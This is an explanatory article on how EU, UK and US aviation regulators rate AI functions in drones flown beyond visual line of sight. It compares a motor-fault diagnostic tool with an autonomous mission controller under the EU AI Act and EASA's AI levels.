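# How regulators rate AI in drones flown beyond visual line of sight: mission control compared with diagnostic tools

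## Flight beyond visual line of sight and the work AI does in it

In beyond visual line of sight (BVLOS) flight, the person responsible for a drone cannot see it well enough to keep it clear of other aircraft, people and obstacles. Operators fly this way to inspect power lines and railways, deliver parcels and survey disaster areas, and they can use artificial intelligence (AI) for parts of the work. AI diagnostic tools report or predict the drone's condition and leave any action to a person. AI mission controllers choose and carry out actions for the whole flight, such as changing the route, diverting or landing.

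Aviation regulators generally ask for more evidence about a mission controller than about a diagnostic tool. The controller's output moves the aircraft directly, so the aircraft can act on an error without anyone approving it first. A person who notices the error may have only seconds to correct it, and the error may occur while the radio link is down and nobody is watching. A diagnostic tool's reading usually goes to a technician on the ground, who has time to inspect the part and can catch a wrong reading unless they have stopped checking.

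### What changes when nobody can see the drone

A drone that weighs 10 kg and measures 2 m across might fly along a power line at up to 20 m/s (72 km/h) while a person in a remote centre supervises it. A pilot standing under the line would hear a helicopter coming, look up and steer the drone away. The remote supervisor has only a map, a radio link and perhaps some video.

The link carries commands to the drone and returns its position, status and pictures. It also adds delay. If the signal takes half a second each way and the supervisor takes four seconds to notice a problem and react, the drone has flown 100 m before the command takes effect. Hills, distance or interference can also cut the link. The drone then hovers and waits for the signal, flies back to its launch point, or lands, depending on how it was programmed. None of these responses is safe everywhere. A straight return may cross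 the line the drone was inspecting, and a vertical landing may end on a road.

While a link is down, the software on board also has to make every decision, because the remote pilot cannot intervene. Under UK law a flight is autonomous only if the remote pilot cannot intervene, and anyone who can intervene, even just by exception, counts as the remote pilot. The Law Commission of England and Wales (2026), which advises the government on law reform, recommended keeping that definition in *Aviation Autonomy*. It also noted that the UK drone rules do not address flights that switch between piloted and autonomous phases. A lost link causes much the same switch, but unplanned.

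Because the pilot cannot watch for other aircraft, the drone needs a detect and avoid function to find them and keep clear of them. The US Government Accountability Office (GAO, 2026) found in *Transforming Aviation* that most US waivers for BVLOS flight rely on ADS-B, a system in which an aircraft broadcasts its GPS position, altitude and speed at least once a second to receivers on the drone or on the ground. But the rules exempt some gliders, balloons, crop dusters and helicopters from carrying a transmitter, and several of these fly as low as drones do. Cameras, microphones and ground radar can find aircraft that do not broadcast, though stakeholders told the GAO that adding such equipment creates other problems, including weight. Crewed aircraft in the US may not receive ADS-B broadcasts from the drone either, since federal rules generally prohibit or limit them for certain drones, partly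 because large numbers of drones could saturate the frequencies.

Suppose a drone flying at 20 m/s meets a helicopter approaching head-on at 60 m/s. The gap closes at 80 m/s, so a sensor that first detects the helicopter at 2 km gives only 25 seconds' warning. A radar that sweeps every 12 seconds, the slow end of the range the GAO gives, would supply two more positions in that time. With most equipment, the operator must then steer the drone clear manually over the link. Some drones carry software that uses the sensor's input to manoeuvre the aircraft without the operator, which removes the link delay but also the person who might have caught a mistake.

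Regulators do not require detect and avoid everywhere. The UK's Civil Aviation Authority (CAA) treats airspace very close to certain structures as an "atypical air environment" because crewed aircraft seldom enter it. The CAA's *Future of Flight* (2025), a roadmap for BVLOS operations, gives power-line inspection as an example of flying in such airspace and lists no detect-and-avoid requirement for it, although the drone does broadcast its position and receive the broadcasts of others. Whether avoidance software is essential can therefore depend on the route.

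Automation also lets one person supervise several drones. The Law Commission found no specific UK law against this outside the "open" category, which covers the lowest-risk flights, and would leave the CAA to set any limit on numbers case by case. Supervising ten drones on ten quiet lines may take very little attention, but two lost links in a thunderstorm may demand more than one person can give. The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) says in its *Safety Framework for Aircraft Automation* (2025) that automation in general may reduce a pilot's workload in normal operations but increase it in demanding ones, including when something fails. Pilots also get worse at tasks they seldom perform by hand, and this applies to a supervisor who intervenes only twice a year.

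### From sensing to action

Between an event and the drone's response lie four steps: sensing, analysis, decision and action. AI can do the work of any of them.

The inspection drone has two AI functions. Function A, a diagnostic tool, predicts motor faults for the maintenance team. It can warn, for example, that the left rear motor will probably need new bearings within twenty flying hours. Function B, a mission controller, replans the route, avoids traffic and picks emergency landing sites. It sends its decisions directly to the flight controls.

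| Step | Function A: motor faults | Function B: route, traffic and landing |
|---|---|---|
| Sensing | Collects vibration, current and temperature from each motor | Collects position, camera images and traffic broadcasts |
| Analysis | Estimates how likely each motor is to fail, and how soon | Predicts the helicopter's path and finds ground clear of people |
| Decision | None: the maintenance team decides whether to replace the motor | Selects a new route or a landing site |
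| Action | None: a technician does the work | Commands the turn, the descent or the landing |

Function A stops after the second step, while Function B completes every step and has authority, meaning it can decide without another party's approval.

The CAA's *Speaking a Common Language* (2024), a guide to terminology, states that the degree of human control over a task does not correlate with the risk of the task itself, though reducing that control may create new risks. An AI function that reaches further along the chain is therefore not necessarily more dangerous. For example, a function that aims and zooms the drone's camera carries out its own decisions without anyone's approval, but its typical error means only that aழ second photograph is needed. Function B rates high because its actions move a 10 kg aircraft near people and other traffic and leave little time for correction.

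Function A touches no controls, but its rating depends partly on how people use it. It matters a great deal if the maintenance team stops inspecting motors and replaces them only when the software issues a warning, because the drone then flies with any fault the software misses. In a paper for Asia-Pacific aviation authorities, the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA, 2026) says an AI tool may need no qualification (a formal demonstration that people can rely on it) if an approved organisation fully and independently verifies its output. If the organisation relies on the output in safety-related work without such a check, EASA wants the tool qualified to a level that matches the risk.

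Whether a tool is diagnostic or part of mission control also depends on what its output is connected to. If an engineer connects function A's warning to an automatic landing command, the diagnostic tool becomes the first stage of a mission controller, even though its own code is unchanged.

### Pre-programmed and learned functions

Handling the hazards above doesn't require AI. The automatic return after a lost link is often a short list of instructions that an engineer wrote: after ten seconds without a signal, climb to 60 m, fly to the launch point, descend. A tester can read the list and try every branch. In its strategy for regulating AI, the CAA (2024) describes conventional software as a defined sequence of steps that suits tasks with clear rules.

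A learned function has no such list. Its developers start with a mathematical function that has a fixed structure and adjustable parameters, and a training procedure changes the parameters until the outputs match patterns in example data. For function A, the examples could be past motor records, each labelled with whether the motor later failed. For the part of function B that picks landing sites, they could be aerial photographs on which people have marked roads, water and crowds. The method is attractive because developers don't have to describe what a road looks like from 60 m up in the rain, which nobody could do completely.

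Learning from data also makes such a function hard to check. For conventional aviation software, engineers break a requirement for the whole aircraft down into requirements for each system and eventually for the code, and verify each layer against the one above. EASA notes that learned behaviour may be difficult to describe fully in this way, because performance depends heavily on the data, and that such systems may be sensitive to changes in the conditions of use. For example, a model trained only on summer photographs might classify a snow-covered pond as a level field.

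How much harder the checking gets depends on whether the model stops learning before the flight. The CAA distinguishes frozen models, which stay constant in operation, from models that learn online, which keep changing in use. Developers can retrain a frozen model on new data, but only offline. The CAA considers frozen models deterministic and, under certain conditions and assumptions, predictable. A predictable model can still be wrong, and a frozen model that misjudges a pond will make the same mistake every time it is shown that pond. With online learning, the function that lands the drone may differ from the one that passed the tests. The aerospace industry currently concentrates on frozen models, which the CAA considers reasonable. Functions A and B both contain frozen models.

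Whether a function is learned is separate from whether it has authority over the aircraft. The pre-programmed return has full control but contains no AI, while function A is learned but controls nothing. The CAA likewise defines automation, autonomy and AI separately. The Air Current, an aviation news outlet, reported that Kathy Abbott, the FAA's chief scientific adviser on flight-deck human factors, said her agency does not see automation as synonymous with AI. Function B is the difficult case because it is learned and has authority, so its behaviour is hard to verify and it acts on the aircraft before anyone can look at the result.

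### Who regulates, and whether they use these two tiers

In the EU, EASA prepares the common rules and assesses the designs of higher-risk drones, while national aviation authorities authorise most individual operations. In the UK, the CAA does both jobs. BVLOS flight there needs the CAA's authorisation or, for the highest-risk operations, certification. The CAA intends to oversee the software systems that contain AI models and the functions those systems perform, and does not expect to certify the models directly.

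In the US, the FAA regulates BVLOS flights, and operators currently need a waiver or an exemption to fly them. The GAO counted more than 1,000 approved waivers by December 2025. A general rule, Part 108, is meant to replace much of this case-by-case work. According to *FAA Approaches December Deadline for Part 108 Rule* (Ryan, 2026), the FAA proposed the rule in August 2025 and has until 7 December 2026 to issue the final version, which was still under federal review on 3 December.

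EASA sorts AI into levels by the relationship between the system and its human user. The CAA has adopted a scale from JARUS, an international group of drone regulators, that runs from 0 (manual operation) to 5 (full automation, where no human can intervene). None of the three agencies uses "mission-level" and "diagnostic" as the tiers of its published scale for AI or automation, and neither the EASA nor the JARUS scale has a separate category for motor diagnostics. Function B would still normally rate above function A on either scale because of the human's role.

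The FAA comes closest to distinguishing function B from function A. Its framework separates control automation, such as an autopilot, which governs some aspect of the flight, from information automation, such as assessing the health of aircraft systems, which calculates, integrates and presents information. The agency says the criteria for approval will differ with the type of task. It also insists on rating specific tasks, never the aircraft as a whole, so function B would count as at least three tasks, which could fall into different categories. Route changes might be "supervised", meaning that a person must monitor them and be able to take over, while choosing a landing site with the link down might be "autonomous", meaning that a person has no means to do the task.

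The framework is a set of non-binding guiding principles, though, which the FAA offered as an initial step. In its *Drone Normalization Strategy Report* (2026), the FAA plans to use the framework to enable more complex drone operations, but does not set out approval criteria for either kind of task.

More binding texts are on the way in Europe. The trade site Unmanned Airspace reported that EASA has proposed detailed specifications for trustworthy AI in aviation, in response to the EU's AI Act, and planned a second proposal for 2026 to add them to the rules for each branch of aviation. In June 2026 EASA also extended its draft guidance to advanced automation, including operations in which the human user is remote or absent, as in much BVLOS flying. The UK is moving more slowly. In *Enabling Safe AI-Driven Innovation in UK Aviation* (2026), a letter to ministers, the CAA's chair promises initial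 guidance on AI early in 2027.

Several separate tests currently tend to rate control higher. Under EU law, one test is whether the AI is a safety component, meaning a part that performs a safety function or whose failure endangers people or property. Other tests grade the AI's authority, the severity of the worst effect of its failure, and the risk of the whole operation, which the EU and the UK assess with a method called SORA. Function B tends to score high on both authority and severity. Function A always scores low on authority, but its severity score can rise if a maintenance team relies on it blindly.

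## Checking whether EU law counts the AI as high-risk

The EU's AI Act, a general law on artificial intelligence that entered into force in August 2024, applies most of its detailed requirements to "high-risk" systems. To determine whether function A or function B is high-risk, the drone's manufacturer has to answer three questions. Is it an AI system? Is it a safety component of a product covered by certain EU laws, or itself such a product? Must that product pass an assessment by an outside body? None of these questions is about how much authority the AI has, so a motor-fault predictor and a mission controller can fall into the same class.

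A "yes" to all three has less immediate effect for a drone than for, say, a medical device. EU lawmakers left aviation to its own rules, so the high-risk requirements will bind a drone maker only once those rules include them. EASA is still drafting the requirements for aviation.

The European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, amended the Act and took effect on 27 July 2026. It changed the definition of a safety component, postponed the high-risk rules and altered the list of articles that apply to aviation. Anything written before that date, including the guidelines that the European Commission drafted in May, needs checking against the new text.

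### Is it an AI system?

The law firm Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) sets out the Act's current wording. Under Article 3, an AI system is a machine-based system that operates with some autonomy and infers from its input how to generate outputs, such as predictions, recommendations or decisions, that can influence physical or virtual environments. It may adapt after deployment but doesn't have to, so frozen models qualify. Functions A and B are both AI systems, because A infers a prediction from vibration data and B infers a decision from images and traffic broadcasts.

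The pre-programmed return after a lost link probably isn't an AI system, because it infers nothing. A lot of drone software is harder to classify. In sUAS News' *The Drone in the Room*, Richard Ryan, a barrister who specialises in drone law, places obstacle avoidance and "follow me" tracking in a "messy middle". Engineers have told him that their navigation system is "just maths", but he points out that this is also true of every neural network.

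The provider must answer these questions. The provider is whoever develops the system and sells it or puts it into service under its own name. Putting a system into service includes using it oneself, so an inspection company that trains a fault predictor on its own maintenance records is a provider even if it never sells a copy.

### Is it a safety component?

A part is a safety component if it performs a safety function, which since July means that its intended purpose is to prevent or mitigate risks to the health and safety of people or to property. A part is also a safety component if its failure or malfunction endangers people or property, whatever the provider meant it to do.

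The Omnibus also added an exclusion to Article 6, under which AI used solely for non-safety aspects of user assistance, efficiency, automation, convenience or quality control is not a safety component. Under the article's next paragraph, however, AI whose failure would endanger health and safety still counts as one, so a vendor can't take function B out of the high-risk class by calling it automation.

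Function B clearly meets both grounds. Its traffic avoidance is meant to prevent collisions, and a bad choice of landing site could injure someone. The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) give close parallels in rail and road transport. A train system intended to monitor speed limits and prevent collisions qualifies because of its purpose. Lane assistance in a car may qualify because of its possible consequences, since it could steer the car into a crash, even if the manufacturer offers it as a comfort feature.

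Function A is the more surprising case. The Commission's examples of safety functions include AI that detects whether parts "whose failure may lead to harm" are worn and may need replacing, which is almost a description of function A. A drone with four motors will usually come down if one of them stops. Damage to property counts as well as injury, so a fall onto the power line would matter even with nobody underneath.

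A fault predictor can still fall outside the definition, but it has to fail both tests. Its stated purpose must be something other than safety, and a wrong output must leave people and property no worse off. For the second test, the Commission counts missed faults and false alarms as failures, along with gradual loss of accuracy and late outputs. It wants more than a theoretical possibility of harm, and it disregards purely financial loss. Four versions of the same software show how the result changes:

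| Version of function A | Safety component? |
|---|---|
| The provider sells it for planning spare-part orders, and technicians inspect every motor at fixed intervals regardless | Probably not: a missed fault disrupts the orders, and the inspection still finds the worn bearing |
| The inspections stay, but the manual describes the software as preventing motor failures in flight | Yes, by purpose |
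| The provider sells it to cut maintenance costs, and technicians replace a motor only after a warning | Yes, by consequence: the drone flies with any fault that the software misses |
| A warning triggers an automatic landing | Yes, on both grounds |

The provider has much more control over the first ground, purpose, than over the second, consequences. The provider's own instructions, technical documents and sales material define the purpose, so one sentence in a brochure can decide the matter. The Commission assesses consequences from the system's architecture and an analysis of how it can fail. A provider that wants to rely on the first row would be wise to write the fixed inspections into the instructions, since its argument fails if customers drop them.

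In the draft guidelines' drone example, AI on a farm drone that forecasts yields or optimises irrigation is not a safety component, although according to a footnote it may become one if its failure could endanger someone. AI that decides where to spray chemicals may also count as one, because it could fail to account for people nearby.

Function A, the predictor, still needs the same check if it runs on a server in the maintenance workshop instead of on the aircraft, because the Commission says that an add-on or a remote service can be high-risk. The law firm Gowling WLG reads the guidelines as allowing authorities to treat interconnected AI systems as one system, so a provider can't rely on splitting software into modules to avoid high-risk status. If function B reroutes the drone whenever function A reports a weak motor, the provider should expect an authority to assess the two together.

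This reading rests on draft guidelines that are not binding, as the Commission acknowledges in a companion chapter, *Draft Guidelines on the classification on high-risk AI* (2026). Only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act with authority. The guidelines also predate the July amendment, the Omnibus, whose stated aim was to stop the high-risk class from growing too wide. But the Omnibus defines a safety function in nearly the same words that the Commission used in May, when it put worn-part detection on its list, so that example probably still holds under the narrower definition. The consultation closed on 23 July 2026, according to the law firm Arendt. Secure Privacy, a compliance software vendor, reports that the Commission aims to adopt the final version by the end of the year.

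### Does the drone need an outside assessment?

A safety component is high-risk only if a law listed in the Act's Annex I covers the product it belongs to and that product must undergo a third-party conformity assessment. In this assessment, a body other than the manufacturer checks whether the product meets the legal requirements.

Section A of Annex I lists laws on products such as toys, lifts and medical devices, and the Act applies directly to AI in those products. Section B lists laws, mostly on transport, that keep their own approval systems. Its aviation entry covers the design, production and placing on the market of unmanned aircraft and their engines, propellers, parts and remote-control equipment. The entry does not cover crewed aircraft or how an operator flies a drone.

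The Commission explains the third-party condition through the standard assessment procedures of EU product law, which range from a manufacturer's internal checks to full inspection of design and production. Some laws let a manufacturer assess its own product only if it follows officially recognised technical standards. In the Commission's view, choosing that option doesn't take the AI out of the high-risk class, because the law still requires extra scrutiny of the product. Under the Omnibus, an outside assessment doesn't meet the condition if the law requires it solely because of radio spectrum or electromagnetic interference, with no effect on health and safety. This matters for any product with a radio link.

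The Commission's examples for this condition are toys, machinery and radio equipment, and the condition is harder to apply to drones. If EASA has to certify the inspection drone's design, an outside body has clearly assessed the product, so function B is high-risk. Function A is too, unless it matches the first row of the table. But for many lower-risk operations, a national authority authorises the flights and relies largely on what the manufacturer or operator declares about the drone. The authority has then approved the operation, whereas the condition in Article 6(1) concerns the product. On a plain reading, function B would therefore not be high-risk on that drone, although it could fail in the same way. Which case applies depends largely on the operation's risk rating under SORA.

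AI can also count as high-risk if its use is listed in Annex III, which includes safety components in the supply of electricity. Functions A and B protect the drone and the people around it, so they don't fall under that use. A third function that examines the photographs and decides which cracked insulators need urgent replacement might fall under it. The provider would have to check that function separately, and the Act would apply to it directly.

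### How the requirements reach a drone

When AI in a medical device is classified as high-risk, Articles 8 to 15 apply. These cover risk management, training data, technical documentation, record-keeping, information for users, human oversight, accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity. For AI in a drone, Article 2(2) limits the applicable provisions to Article 6(1), Article 60a and Articles 102 to 112, none of which sets requirements for how a manufacturer designs or tests function B.

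Read literally, Article 2(2) exempts only high-risk systems. Oddly, this means that a version of function A that is not high-risk remains subject to the Act's general provisions, including the Article 4 duty to support staff in learning about AI, while function B, the riskier system, is exempt from that duty.

Article 108 of the AI Act amends the EU's basic aviation law, Regulation 2018/1139. When the Commission adopts detailed aviation rules on AI systems that are safety components, it must take into account the requirements in Articles 8 to 15 of the AI Act. According to the European Parliament and Council, it should also consider aviation's technical specifics and not interfere with the sector's existing authorities and approval procedures. The Omnibus extended the same obligation to seven more articles of the aviation law.

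The instruction refers to safety components but doesn't repeat the condition about outside assessment. An AI function on a drone that needs no outside assessment may therefore fall outside the high-risk class and still face the requirements later, through the drone rules. For most drone makers, the most important part of the test is whether the AI function is a safety component.

"Take into account" is also a fairly weak duty. The Omnibus moved machinery from Section A to Section B, which puts factory robots in a position similar to drones, but lawmakers gave the Commission stricter instructions for machinery. The new machinery rules must reflect the high-risk requirements and several duties on quality management and incident reporting, and they must apply by 2 August 2028. The instruction for aviation omits those extra duties and sets no such deadline. This gives the Commission more freedom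 to adapt the requirements to aircraft, but leaves drone makers less certain about what the rules will be and when they will apply.

Article 108 has applied since 27 July 2026, so the Commission must already follow it whenever it adopts new aviation rules. The classification test in Article 6(1) applies from 2 August 2028, a year later than lawmakers first planned. The high-risk rules for the uses in Annex III apply from 2 December 2027, a delay of 16 months. Lawmakers postponed both dates partly because technical standards were lacking. The European standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025, according to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline that its research service updated in October 2026. The bodies published one of the standards in October 2026 and are still working on the rest.

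Separate rules cover testing. Ryan argues that regulatory sandboxes, in which companies try out AI under an authority's supervision, suit drones better than almost any other field, because drone developers already test in segregated airspace. Every member state must have a sandbox running by 2 August 2027. But the sandbox articles apply to drones only to the extent that aviation rules have incorporated the high-risk requirements, so drone developers may have to wait longer than others. As an alternative, the new Article 60a allows member states to permit tests in real-world conditions, but does not require them to. A state that permits such tests must first adopt a framework for them, and the provider must agree a test plan with the responsible authority.

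### What EASA has proposed

EASA began to turn the requirements into aviation rules on 10 November 2025 by publishing proposed specifications for trustworthy AI in Notice of Proposed Amendment (NPA) 2025-07, which was open for consultation for three months. EASA intends the specifications to apply first to the branches of aviation named in Article 108 and potentially to others later.

The proposal covers two of EASA's AI levels: Level 1, in which AI assists a person, and Level 2, in which a person and an AI system work as a team. It deals with systems that learn from data, with or without labelled examples, Unmanned Airspace reported. EASA left reinforcement learning (learning by trial and error), knowledge-based systems and generative AI for later.

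Functions A and B both learned from examples, a technique the proposal covers. But if function B picks a landing site while the link is down and nobody can intervene, it probably belongs in Level 3 (advanced automation), which the proposal doesn't cover. EASA's June 2026 draft guidance does explore Level 3 and reinforcement learning, but it is a concept paper, not a rule.

The specifications are also generic until the second proposal, due in 2026, ties them to particular aviation rules. EASA's terms of reference, *Artificial intelligence trustworthiness*, list 17 regulations and regulatory frameworks that the agency intends to amend. The most relevant here are Regulation 2019/945 on drones as products, Regulation 2019/947 on drone operations, and Regulation 2024/1107 on the airworthiness of certified drones. Until those three change, no drone rule refers to the specifications, but an applicant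 can use them to preview what EASA will want.

In its paper for a September 2026 conference, EASA still described NPA 2025-07 as a proposal and did not mention a second proposal. New dates should come with its next full safety plan, which EASA expects towards the end of 2026 and which will apply from 2027.

### Complaints about cost and uncertainty

Companies object to both the expense and the lack of clarity. Digital Watch's *EU aviation regulator opens debate on AI oversight and safety* reports warnings that adapting to EASA's framework may take significant investment, particularly for firms with limited resources. Aviation companies are also weighing whether the demands will slow development. Beyond aviation, IAPP's *European Commission delivers draft high-risk AI guidelines after delays* reports that more than 110 EU businesses were among those who lobbied for a two-year pause in enforcing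 the high-risk rules. The Commission had missed its own February 2026 deadline for the guidelines meant to explain who was affected.

EU lawmakers conceded part of this in the Omnibus, writing that the compliance burden had proved heavier than expected and that the old definition of a safety component was too unclear for providers to apply. They responded with the new definition and the delay, which was shorter than companies had asked for.

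EASA says the effort should be proportionate to the safety risk and to how far people rely on the AI. It also says consultation will help it balance strict assurance against room for innovation. AIN's *EASA Opens First Artificial Intelligence Consultation* (2026) quotes the agency as expecting the framework to "significantly reduce the operational safety risks" of high-risk AI, while allowing controlled experiments in lower-risk areas.

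That principle is reasonable, but a small company can't use it to set a budget. The cost of approving function B depends on which evidence the drone rules eventually require, and EASA's terms of reference provided for only a "light" impact assessment. Small drone makers may also miss out on the relief that the Omnibus gives smaller firms. For example, the Omnibus lets smaller firms submit simplified technical documentation under Article 11, but that article doesn't apply directly to AI in drones. Small drone makers will get the same concession only if the Commission writes it into the aviation rules.

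## Setting the AI level from the authority the system holds

Unlike the AI Act's test, EASA's scale depends on how much authority an AI system has. The agency gives each AI-based system a level from 0 to 3B, according to the work the system does and how far a person can check or override it. The level helps determine which of EASA's objectives an applicant has to meet. A motor-fault predictor is normally rated 1A, near the bottom. A mission controller can be rated anywhere from 2A to 3B, depending on design choices that may look minor, such as what the drone does when the radio link fails.

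The scale comes from EASA's Concept Paper on AI, which sets out what the agency expects to ask of applicants before it writes binding rules. Issue 02, *Guidance for Level 1 & 2 machine learning applications* (2024), contains the detailed classification rules. Proposed Issue 03, released on 3 June 2026, is still a draft.

### Describing the system first

EASA wants a full description of the system before the applicant picks a level, because the description settles most of the answer. The applicant:

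1. lists the people who will interact with the AI, with their roles, responsibilities and expected training;
2. names the high-level tasks that each of them performs with it;
3. decides what counts as the AI-based system;
4. writes a concept of operations, which describes how people will use the system, in what conditions, and how they and the AI divide the tasks;
5. documents how the users' views influenced the design;
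6. breaks the system's functions down and allocates each one to a piece of hardware or software, marking the pieces that contain AI;
7. assigns the AI level and justifies it.

EASA wants the applicant to state tasks at the highest level at which the person and the AI interact. For function A, the user is a maintenance technician and the high-level task is to keep the motors fit to fly. For function B, the user is the remote pilot and the task is to complete the inspection safely. "Tell roads from fields" would be too detailed, because the pilot never interacts with the AI on that task.

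Everything inside a system's boundary gets the same level, so an applicant who declares all the drone's AI to be one system gives the fault predictor the mission controller's level. EASA relies on the definitions that each branch of aviation already uses to set the boundary. For airborne equipment, a system is a combination of interrelated items that performs a specific function. Functions A and B have different users and tasks, and neither uses the other's output, so an applicant can reasonably treat them as two systems.

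The applicant defines the AI's authority in the concept of operations, which consists largely of scenarios. Each scenario starts with a triggering event and describes how the person and the AI respond. For example, a scenario in which a helicopter appears ahead would show whether function B proposes a turn or makes one. EASA also expects scenarios in which the AI is not performing as it should. For a BVLOS drone, the applicant also needs scenarios in which the radio link has failed, or the AI level may be set too low.

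The same document defines the operational domain, the declared conditions (such as weather, terrain and traffic) in which the system is meant to work. EASA also wants the applicant to record where one limit depends on another. For example, the drone might tolerate a 12 m/s wind over open fields but only 8 m/s beside a tower.

### Four kinds of work and seven levels

EASA based the scale on a paper that Raja Parasuraman, Thomas Sheridan and Christopher Wickens published in 2000. They started from a four-stage model of how people process information and argued that each stage has an equivalent that a machine can take over. They called these equivalents information acquisition, information analysis, decision-making and action implementation. The four correspond to the inspection drone's steps from sensing to action.

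In the 2000 model, a designer can automate each kind of work to a different degree. A machine might do nearly all the analysis and none of the deciding. A research project called HARVIS used the model in 2019 to separate automation that supports a person from automation that does the job by itself. EASA kept that distinction and added authority. It uses four terms for the control that a person keeps over an automatic function:

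- Directed: the user can check every decision and intervene in every action, and so has full authority.
- Supervised: the system takes some decisions and actions fairly independently. The user monitors it, can intervene in every action, and shares its picture of the situation. The user has partial authority.
- Safeguarded: the user oversees the operation and, after an alert, can override selected decisions and actions when safety or security requires it. The user has limited authority.
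- Non-supervised: no user takes part in the operation, so nobody can override the system.

The table combines Issue 02's levels with Level 0, which EASA described in its September 2026 conference paper.

| AI level | What the system does | The user's authority |
|---|---|---|
| 0: Non-decisional information automation | Acquires and analyses information, with no link to decision-making | No direct interaction with the system |
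| 1A: Human augmentation | Supports information acquisition or analysis | Full |
| 1B: Human assistance | Supports decision-making | Full |
| 2A: Human-AI cooperation | Makes directed decisions and carries out actions automatically | Full |
| 2B: Human-AI collaboration | Makes and carries out decisions automatically under supervision | Partial |
| 3A: Safeguarded advanced automation | Makes and carries out decisions automatically, with a human safeguard | Limited, after an alert |
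| 3B: Non-supervised advanced automation | Makes and carries out decisions automatically without supervision | Not applicable |

The user has full authority at levels 1A, 1B and 2A, so these levels differ only in how much of the work the machine does. From 2B upwards, the machine does all four kinds of work, and the levels differ in how much control the user has given up.

### Rules for hard cases

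Real systems often fit several rows. For example, a mission controller senses, analyses, decides and acts, and it may request approval in one situation but not in another. Issue 02 gives the whole system the highest level that any of its capabilities reaches.

EASA's level is static because it feeds into the development process, before anyone flies the drone. On many other scales of automation, an aircraft can move up and down as the phase of flight changes or equipment fails. Suppose function B has an "advise" mode, in which the pilot approves each new route, and an "auto" mode, in which it reroutes by itself. A company that expects to use the auto mode only twice a year still has to develop the system to that mode's level. Telling pilots not to use the auto mode wouldn't lower the level, because the level reflects what the system can do. The company would have to remove the mode from the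 product.

If the applicant is unsure between two levels, the higher one applies. To use the lower level, the applicant must explain why a person actually has the control that level assumes.

EASA also warns applicants not to slice a system into small functions and rate each one, because this can push the level too high. For example, Function B's landing-site finder contains a model that labels every patch of an aerial photograph as road, water or grass. It produces thousands of labels per second, too many for anyone to supervise, so the model might look like non-supervised automation if rated alone. But the pilot's task is to land the drone safely, and if the pilot approves the final site, the system as a whole leaves that decision to a person.

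Under the FAA's task-by-task approach, function B's route changes and emergency landings could fall into different categories, but EASA's rules give both the higher of the two levels. The FAA's method describes the drone more precisely. EASA's gives the developer a single target but may require extra work on the functions with less authority.

Finally, Issue 02 classifies only systems that contain machine learning. It leaves out tasks that the human performs alone or that belong to conventional subsystems. This exclusion is very useful for drones that lose their link.

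### Rating the fault predictor and the mission controller

Here are the likely levels for function A, for a program that recommends whether to take off, and for three versions of function B:

| Function | Likely level |
|---|---|
| Function A tells a technician how likely each motor is to fail | 1A |
| A go/no-go recommender advises the pilot before take-off | 1B |
| Function B, version 1, proposes a route or landing site and flies there once the pilot accepts | 2A |
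| Function B, version 2, reroutes by itself while one pilot watches one drone and can reverse any move | 2B |
| Function B, version 3, flies each of ten drones, and one pilot steps in after an alert | 3A |

Function A is Level 1A because a prediction that only adds to what the user knows counts as augmentation. Level 1B begins when the AI supports a choice between courses of action, so the wording of a warning can change the level. "The left rear motor has a 70% chance of failing within twenty flying hours" is a prediction, while "Replace the left rear motor before the next flight" is a recommendation. A message that the motor will probably need new bearings falls between the two, so a cautious applicant would choose 1B.

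Developers already use the scale to describe their own tools, sometimes with loose reasoning. *Traceable LLM-Generated Hazard Scenarios for Operational Safety Analysis of Aviation Systems* (2026) describes a tool that uses a database of incident reports to suggest combinations of hazards to aviation safety analysts. The paper places the tool at 1A partly because no decision is delegated to the model. That reason rules out only the levels above 1B, since no system at 1A or 1B makes decisions. The paper's better argument is that the tool widens the analyst's view of what could go wrong, which is augmentation.

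The go/no-go recommender combines the motor predictions with the battery charge and the weather, then advises the pilot to fly or stay on the ground. A choice between two options is enough for Level 1B. In one of EASA's examples, the pilot either accepts a suggested radio frequency or corrects it.

Issue 02 is inconsistent about systems like version 1 of function B. The introduction says that the user carries out all the actions at Level 1. A later note says that a Level 1 system may carry out actions automatically and that this doesn't affect its classification. Yet the boundary rules place a system at 2A if it automatically carries out a course of action that the user has chosen, such as configuring an aircraft for landing. This last rule fits version 1 most closely, and the rule about doubt also places it at 2A.

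In version 2, the function turns the drone away from traffic without the pilot's prior approval. It shows the pilot the traffic it has detected and its planned action, and the pilot and the function can reassign tasks between them during the flight. EASA's model for 2B is a virtual co-pilot that shares work with a human pilot, communicates in ordinary language and adjusts plans during the flight. A drone that turned by itself without giving the pilot a usable picture of the traffic would be hard to fit into 2B, because the definition includes shared awareness.

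Level 2 also requires that the user can intervene in every decision or action, which is hard to achieve at a distance. With link delay and reaction time, a countermand can take five seconds to take effect, and a three-second avoidance turn would already be over. The classification rules set no time limit for intervention, so an applicant might argue that the pilot can still reverse the turn afterwards. A better solution is to display the planned turn early. If a sensor detects a helicopter 25 seconds away, function B can show its plan and wait ten seconds before acting, giving the pilot time to object.

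Version 3 closely matches EASA's example of Level 3A, in which one operator supervises a fleet of drones and ends a drone's flight after an alert. Such an operator can't meet the precondition for Level 2 because nobody can check every decision. If ten drones each change course every two minutes, the operator faces a decision every 12 seconds on average, all day. The operator therefore relies on alerts and keeps only the power to override when safety requires it.

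*Agentic Harness for Drone Command and Control* (Ramos Silva and Burke, 2026) describes a comparable controller, in which large language models command drones through a server that checks each command and can refuse it. The engineers who built it reach the same level, judging that it would most likely be 3A under EASA's draft, though they don't claim that it conforms. They also acknowledge that the server constrains the AI without alerting an operator. This gap is significant because the human's authority at 3A applies only after an alert.

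### When the link fails

Version 2 is at 2B only if function B gives up control when the link fails. If function B instead keeps flying the drone, picks a landing site and descends, nobody can override it for those few minutes, which fits EASA's description of non-supervised automation. Because the level is static and reflects the system's highest capability, a drone that does this once in a hundred flights is rated at the higher level for all of them.

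Whether that level is 3A or 3B is less clear. Issue 02 separates the two only by whether a user is present in the loop of operations, and it describes this boundary as provisional. A pilot who is at the desk but cut off from the drone could be counted as present or absent, so under the rule about doubt, the applicant should assume 3B. The same applies to version 3 if its drones keep making their own decisions after losing contact.

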